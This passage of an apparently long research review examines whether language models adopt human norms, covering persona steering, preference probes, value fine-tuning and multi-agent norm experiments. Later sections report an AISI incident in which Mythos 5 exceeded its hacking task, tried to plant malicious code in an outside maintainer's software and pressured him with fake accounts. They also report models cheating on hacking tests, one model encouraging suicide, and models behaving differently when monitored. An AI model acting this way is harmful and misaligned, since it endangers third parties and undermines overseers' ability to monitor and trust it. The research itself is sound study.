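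The form of the text mattered little. A direction taken from stories about Alex made dialogue at least as evil as one taken from dialogue did. Results were less consistent in another model, Apertus-8B, where directions for evil taken from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

Sparse features also suggest that the model uses some of the same representations for the Assistant as for other people. Marks and colleagues describe features that are active when people in pretraining text are sarcastic or secretive, and that make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers add them to the model's activations. They also describe a "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found while studying emergent misalignment. It is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening or weakening it makes GPT-4o more or less misaligned. Training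 on bad advice thus seems to have drawn on what the model had learned from such characters. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those formed later, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much the Assistant inherits.

### One preference direction for opposed characters

A norm has to influence choices, so researchers have also looked for something like a preference. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to do. They used these choices to calculate how much the model favored each task, then trained a probe to predict these preferences from its activations.

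The probe was trained only on the default Assistant, then tested on other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to run opposite to the Assistant's (a correlation of −0.15). Its predictions correlated weakly with the evil character's preferences (0.24), but a probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have produced a negative correlation. Under the evil prompt, the probe also scored harmful tasks higher than harmless ones, the reverse of their order under the Assistant.

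The direction also affected choices. Adding it to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other raised the chance of choosing the favored task from about 5 to 95 percent, averaged across six characters. This could make even the evil character choose the kinder task. In open conversation, though, adding the same direction made that character more evil.

The direction therefore seems to represent something like "good, by the standards of whoever is speaking." In this experiment, the ratings changed when the character changed, so a probe showing that a model rates lying as bad may show only that the current character dislikes lying.

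Characters may not share a representation of preferences in every model. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, steering produced no comparable effect, and the probe barely worked when the researchers moved it between the Assistant and a version fine-tuned into a sadist. In a small Llama model, however, a similar probe carried over to characters created by fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models might have room to represent their characters' preferences separately.

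### How firmly the Assistant stays in place

If a model's ratings depend on who is speaking, it matters how reliably the model speaks as the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default Assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Analysts, reviewers and tutors lie toward the Assistant's end of the axis, and ghosts, hermits and bards lie toward the other.

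Adding this direction to base models made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants or other helpful people, and claim a religious purpose less often. The Assistant seems to have developed from the helpful human characters in pretraining text.

To test how well models stay near the Assistant's end of the axis, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed there while coding or editing, but drifted away when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged thoughts of suicide. A model's position depended largely on the latest message, so returning to a practical question might bring it back.

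The further a role moved a model from the Assistant, the more often the model gave harmful answers to a later request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance didn't fully explain the harm, since demon roles led to more of it than angel roles at about the same distance from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the Assistant makes bad behavior possible but not certain.

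They also tested a remedy, called activation capping, that keeps the activations from falling below a chosen point τ on the axis. If v is the axis and h the activations, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Capping does nothing while the model is on the Assistant's side of τ, and otherwise adds just enough of v to bring it back. When prompts assigned a harmful role, capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent, and it had little effect on scores on tests of ability. This is good evidence that being on the Assistant's side of τ helps cause the model's good conduct. It also suggests that much of the models' restraint depends on the Assistant character, and a norm that disappears when a model plays another role fails one of the tests for whether the model holds it.

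### Preferences on the user's turn

The coin-flip experiments, by contrast, suggest that preferences extend beyond the Assistant, because chat models expected a user's coin to favor the harmless task. Nguyen tested whether this bias was connected to the Assistant's own preferences. The bias was usually largest for the harmful tasks that the Assistant most disliked when asked directly. Fine-tuning on bad advice also changed the bias, even though the users in that data made ordinary requests. After training on reckless sports or financial advice, Llama 3.1 8B's coin predictions leaned toward the harmful task.

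The kind of feedback seems to matter too. The OLMo model that acquired the bias in preference training has a relative that went through the same stages but never developed it. The relative's preference data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of chat replies.

Nguyen offers two explanations, similar to those of Marks and colleagues. Either the Assistant affects how the network portrays other speakers, or post-training has biased the predictor itself. If the predictor itself is biased, it would make less sense to describe the Assistant's norms as part of a role the network plays. In both cases, the preference has made the network worse at prediction, because the coin is fair.

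The experiments can't show which reading is correct. Nguyen suggests training models into several distinct characters and checking whether the bias changes to match each character. If a model trained to be a cynic expected the coin to land the way a cynic would like, that would support the leak reading.

Post-training also makes networks treat their own words differently from others'. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), G. and Lindsey found that chat models were more certain about the next token when reading text they had written themselves than when reading similar replies by other models. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference.

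In OLMo 3 32B, the difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the Assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to text in the user's turn and to text without chat formatting. This may be the start of a distinction between self and others, which a norm about one's own conduct would seem to need. But a model's own replies are also predictable to it, and predictable text makes even a base model more certain, so the effect doesn't require anything like a sense of self.

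### Tracing an answer back to a text

Activations show what a network represents, but not which training texts it learned that from. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the source of the example about shutdown and survival in a desert, was an early attempt to find out. It used influence functions, which estimate how adding one text to the training data would change a model's parameters, and how that change would affect a given answer. The method is appealing for studying third-person text because it can identify a particular story among millions.

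Later work casts doubt on such findings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. The calculation requires rough approximations in a large network and measures changes in parameters, which needn't correspond to changes in behavior. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026) warns that any single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

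Retraining provides a better check. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) scored examples of bad advice by their estimated influence on emergent misalignment, then trained models on selected examples. High-scoring examples produced more misalignment than low-scoring ones, so the estimates had some predictive value. But the researchers couldn't explain what made an example influential. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, yet choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence score, and the most influential examples differed between models. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on the desert story by training a model without it and others like it.

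### Whether sharing makes adoption likely

Shared representations make it possible for a model to adopt a norm from other people's conversations, but they don't by themselves make it likely. A network that already represents an honest stranger in terms that also apply to itself needs only a small change to make the Assistant honest. It also represents a swindler in those terms, so if sharing alone made adoption likely, the model would be likely to adopt both the swindler's conduct and the norm of the person accusing him. OLMo had a direction for evil almost from the start of pretraining, but that doesn't mean it was likely to become evil.

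Something else has to favor one of them, and in these experiments it was usually training on the Assistant's replies. That training could move a whole network toward harmless tasks or, with a few thousand pieces of bad advice, toward harmful ones. Text about other people might do the same if it consistently showed someone like the Assistant keeping a norm, as the story experiments suggest. Researchers could test this inside the network by tracking the direction for honesty before and after training on such text. The default Assistant would have to move toward honesty when nobody had mentioned honesty, stay there when a lie would help with its task, and lie more often when researchers removed the change.

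## Whether finished models act on the norms they know

Users can see what a finished model writes and does, but not its activations. Researchers have tested what finished models know about people's norms, what values they state, and how they act when a norm gets in the way of a task. The models know norms very well but are much less reliable at acting on them.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

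In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues had models estimate the average rating Americans gave to the appropriateness of 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. The scenarios combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario had about 40 ratings.

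The researchers then measured how far each person's ratings and each model's estimates were from the averages. GPT-4.5 came closer than all 555 people. People could give only whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to match, it still beat 553 of the 555. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat between 96 and 99 percent of the people.

The comparison favors the models, because people gave their own ratings and weren't trying to guess the average. If half the raters give a scenario 3 and the other half give it 7, the average is 5. Every person is then off by 2, while a model that answers 5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who judge appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard rather than personal taste. That seems fair, but disagreement among the raters still counts as error only for the people.

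The models also tended to make the same odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted that people would rate waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 on average, but the actual average was 7.7. It predicted 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4. This may be because people seldom write about things so ordinary that nobody would object to them.

Success on this task doesn't show whether a model follows the norms, because the task is to predict what people will say, which pretraining already rewards. A model also has no way to break many of the norms, such as the one against belching in an elevator.

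### Stating values that fit together

People's values tend to form patterns. For example, someone who prizes independence usually also likes novelty and cares less about conformity. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged 19 values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' answers follow the same pattern.

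Researchers gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, a questionnaire with 57 descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to take care of those close to them. Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 to 6. The models answered it 300 times with each of five prompts, and the researchers compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

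When the models received only the questionnaire, their answers didn't correlate with one another the way people's do. Their answers came much closer to the human pattern when the researchers told them to answer as a person with a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Given one value, the models filled in a plausible set of others, so they evidently know which values go together and can play a person who has them.

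The model's failure to reproduce the human pattern without that instruction is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. The human pattern comes from differences between people, some of whom are rebels and some conformists. Running one model 300 times with the same prompt is more like having one person fill in the same form 300 times. That person's answers would differ mostly by accident, so they might show no pattern even if the person's values were coherent. The experiment is a better test of whether a model can imitate a population than of whether the Assistant has consistent values.

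A better check for that is whether the Assistant gives the same answers however researchers word the question. Claude's answers are not entirely consistent. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked for Claude's views than when they asked for "your" views.

### Training on answers to a survey

If a model's stated values influence its choices, training it to state different values should change those choices. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten of Schwartz's values and asked each model to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each statement motivated its actions. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each value, training it to rate that value's statements at 1 and keep its usual ratings for the rest. They also trained a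 control copy on the same statements, with the model's usual ratings for all of them.

The copies' ratings of new statements about the chosen value fell by more than 2 points on average. The researchers then gave the copies posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a large loan to a struggling friend. Someone who values security would probably side with the writer, and someone who doesn't would be less likely to. GPT-4o had labeled each post with a value and the expected verdicts, and two people who checked a sample mostly found the labels reasonable.

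The score for each post is

gain = Δp(low) − Δp(high) + ½ Δp(third)

where Δp is the change in a verdict's probability compared with the control copy. "Low" is the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, "high" is the verdict expected from someone who cares a lot, and "third" is the remaining verdict. If 10 percentage points move from the high verdict to the low one, the gain is 20, so the figures look about twice as large as the shift itself.

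| Value the model learned to rate low | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Achievement | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Self-direction | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Nobody had trained the models on quarrels, but their verdicts moved in the expected direction for most values. The exception was conformity, which the models learned to rate low without becoming more tolerant of people who broke with convention.

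Nie and colleagues traced this partly to wording. About three-quarters of the conformity statements used words of restraint, such as "follow" and "obey", whereas statements about most other values more often described something to pursue. When they reworded the conformity statements to describe actions, the gain became slightly positive in all three models. Rewording statements about self-direction, benevolence and universalism to express restraint made their gains smaller. Many moral norms are prohibitions, so a model might learn less from "don't deceive buyers" than from "tell buyers what you know", even though the two require nearly the same behavior.

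Judging a stranger's quarrel is still closer to stating a norm than to acting on it. The researchers therefore also had some of the copies play text adventures that award points for achievements and record harmful acts. Copies that had learned to rate achievement low scored fewer points in all three models and committed somewhat fewer harmful acts. Copies that had learned to rate power low showed no consistent change. The statements about power concerned things like legitimate authority and a good reputation, which have little to do with the power-seeking that the games record.

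A model's statements about itself can influence its choices, at least when the two concern nearly the same thing. But most of these experiments trained a model to care less about a value. Training the models to give a value the highest rating affected their verdicts much less, perhaps because they already rated most values highly. A developer might therefore gain little from training a model to endorse more strongly a norm it already endorses.

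### Examples that fit two lessons

Models, like people, have to work out the principle behind the conduct they observe. *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, an online discussion, describes a test of this by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) called the Deep Value Benchmark. In the examples, each value was always paired with a writing style; for instance, the kind option might always be formal and the fair option always casual. The researchers then reversed the pairing, so a model could follow the user's apparent value or apparent taste in style, but not both.

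Nine models followed the value 30 percent of the time on average, less often than they would have by guessing. They could recognize the values, because they chose correctly when the researchers told them which option expressed which value. Without that help, they mostly chose based on style.

The models learned only from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. The benchmark therefore tests what a model infers about a user during a conversation, which may differ from what it learns in training. The examples fit a user who likes formal writing just as well as one who values kindness, so following the style isn't strictly a mistake. The result shows which of these two explanations the models favor.

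If honest sellers on a forum also write politely, a model could likewise learn to be polite but not honest. Text that gives the reasons for the sellers' behavior might prevent this, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment with cheese.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The most direct evidence about conduct comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing how well models can hack. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its task and tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected to the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

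*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

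The belief that the targets weren't real resembles the excuses that Bandura thought people use to suspend their own standards. It might also have been an honest mistake in some cases, but a mistake can't easily explain attacks that the model itself, when asked, said would hurt real people. However, the question itself draws attention to harm, which the model may never have considered during a long hacking task. In that case it knew the norm and failed to apply it, rather than weighing it and setting it aside, although the result for the maintainer would be the same.

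The Decoder describes other AISI tests, in which models cheated on hacking exercises. When AISI asked about it, the models described their behavior as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted. GPT-5.6 Sol usually rejected unauthorized actions but still took them occasionally, so it sometimes broke a norm it endorsed. Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged exceptions and considered them acceptable, which means it endorsed a looser norm that allowed some cheating. More training in following its stated norms might help GPT-5.6 Sol, but Mythos Preview would need a different norm.

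### When a model suspects a test

All of these tests would be easier to interpret if the models couldn't tell they were being tested. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, studied how being watched affects a model's language. They had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious, in 100 sessions of up to ten rounds each. Depending on the session, the prompt told the copies that people were evaluating them, that an automated AI system was evaluating them, that nobody was observing, or that university researchers were the audience but weren't evaluating anything.

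The main measure was the variety of the copies' vocabulary, calculated as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Over a debate, it grew by 24.9 percent when the copies believed that university researchers were evaluating them, 20.6 percent when they believed nobody was observing, and 17.7 percent when they had only an audience. In pairwise comparisons, only the difference between evaluation by university researchers and a mere audience was statistically reliable. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 writes differently when watched than when unwatched. It also measured only style, which can change without any change in honesty.

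Newer models often suggest, without being prompted, that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model never breaks a norm when it suspects a test and breaks it half the time otherwise. In 100 test scenarios, it would commit about 50 violations if it suspected nothing, but only about two if it suspected a test in 96 of them. A model that truly holds the norm might lapse once or twice, or not at all, so researchers would have trouble telling the two models apart. Good conduct in the other 96 scenarios does almost nothing to distinguish them, because both models would behave well there.

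But a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that its good conduct is an act. A model that holds the norm would suspect a test just as often, since suspicion depends on how artificial the scenario looks. A girl who hands in a wallet that she guesses a psychologist planted might have handed it in anyway. Suspicion can also make conduct worse, as when Mythos 5 decided that its victims were simulated and went ahead.

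Researchers need to know how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) separates a model's ability to recognize a test from its tendency to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. Anthropic asks Claude for the second in its constitution. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the model during its behavioral audits and linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. According to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much.

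One could estimate the effect by comparing how a model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. But telling these cases apart by reading what the model writes is getting harder. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably also suspect a test without mentioning it. The same report says AISI found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

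### What would count as a norm among models

Most of these tests examine a single model, but norms usually belong to groups whose members react to one another. Three papers from 2026 propose ways to recognize norms in groups of models, based on quite different kinds of evidence.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, ignore what goes on inside the agents and look for a pattern of behavior that passes three tests:

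1. Behavior in the group becomes more uniform.
2. The pattern disappears when the agents can no longer reward or punish one another, or it persists because the group used to enforce it.
3. Similar groups can settle on different patterns.

Driving on the left is a norm, since other countries drive on the right. Animals that all drink at the only water hole aren't following a norm, because the landscape explains their behavior without any enforcement. Trading firms that compete to have the fastest connection do put pressure on each other, but this isn't a norm either, because every such market ends up racing toward the same limit.

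Anagnou and Salge apply these tests to an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which 24 agents met in random pairs and earned points for choosing the same name from a list. Groups settled on a shared name, and different groups settled on different names, so the pattern qualifies as a norm. It is a weak case because the models leaned toward certain names. The experiment also can't show what models would favor on their own, because the researchers supplied the points.

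Anagnou and Salge don't accept evidence from an experiment in which a model gave up a correct answer after reading that all the other participants had given a wrong one, because those participants were lines of text that couldn't react. They call this kind of conformity "emulated", since human communities once enforced it but no community of models ever has. By the same reasoning, a norm against lying that a model learned from forum threads would be emulated, however firmly the model kept it. It could become a norm in their sense if other agents started to reward honesty and punish lies.

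Internalization in Kelman's sense, by contrast, doesn't require that a person's own group ever enforced the norm. Anagnou and Salge grant that fine-tuning is a kind of enforcement, because developers reward some replies over others, but it happens before the model joins any group. A model could therefore pass all five tests for holding a norm while the group it works in has no such norm. Anagnou and Salge also warn against judging an agent by what it says, because it may apologize and promise to change when punished, then behave as before.

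In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) look for evidence that a newcomer can distinguish the rules a group enforces from its members' habits. They put a small model, Gemma-3 4B, in a group with two other agents to answer difficult exam questions. The other agents followed an arbitrary rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble", and shared their reasoning only with those who did the same. They replied "No response" to anyone else. Because the rules were arbitrary, the model can't have learned them in pretraining.

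The newcomer mostly failed to learn the rules when it had only a memory of earlier rounds. It did better when another model inferred the rule and edited the newcomer's answers, but then it also copied habits that nobody enforced. When one agent often inserted a triangle and another often used a particular word, the inferred rule often included both.

The researchers then made the habits a hindrance by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving other agents habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. With nearly every model tried as the editor, the newcomer got fewer questions right and followed the real rule less often. A learner who understood which behavior the group enforced would have skipped the sonnet. Wynn and colleagues contrast the newcomer with children, who copy fewer useless actions when copying hinders them. The finding suggests that models may learn from forum threads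 both what people condemn and what they merely happen to do, without separating the two. But learning from a handful of recent conversations is much harder than learning from millions of threads, where people often say outright what somebody did wrong.

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue that agents might behave the same way whether they cooperate because of a norm, because it benefits them or because they are copying each other. Following Bicchieri, the researchers also want evidence that agents share expectations about what others do and what one ought to do. In their experiment, twelve agents played a game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens per round and could put some into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. For every token an agent gave, it got back only 0.4, and the other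 three members gained 0.4 each.

After each round, the researchers privately asked the agents what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. The agents' answers grew more alike over time, and most of the models also adjusted their contributions toward those answers. On average, an agent that had given two tokens less than it considered acceptable gave about 0.4 tokens more in the next round. GPT-4o-mini barely adjusted its contributions.

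However, asking agents to state their expectations made them give 0.6 to 1.4 tokens more than agents who weren't asked, depending on the model, probably because the researchers showed them their own answers before the next choice. Muralidharan and colleagues also caution that what an agent reports when prompted isn't direct evidence of what the model represents internally. Their criterion relies on a model's statements as well as its behavior, and the tests of cheating and hacking show how unreliable such statements can be.

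Each proposal treats enforcing a norm on others differently. Anagnou and Salge consider it essential that agents can reward or punish one another, and they count a reaction only if it can affect something the other agent acts as if it cares about. Wynn and colleagues test whether a newcomer learns from being shut out, but never ask it to shut anyone out. In the token game, agents rated each other after every round, and those who gave less than their groupmates got worse ratings and became less likely to start new groups. The ratings did little to make low contributors give more, but discussion before the choice had a much larger effect.

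Neither experiment required agents to decide for themselves to enforce anything. The agents who said "No response" were following the design of the experiment, and the prompt in the token game asked for ratings and explained that they would affect future groups. The three-year-olds who protested when a puppet did things the wrong way had no such instructions. Stronger evidence would be a model objecting, unasked, when another agent lied to a buyer, even though objecting delayed its own work. Researchers would then have to test whether the same model would tell that lie itself, because people can enforce rules that they break.
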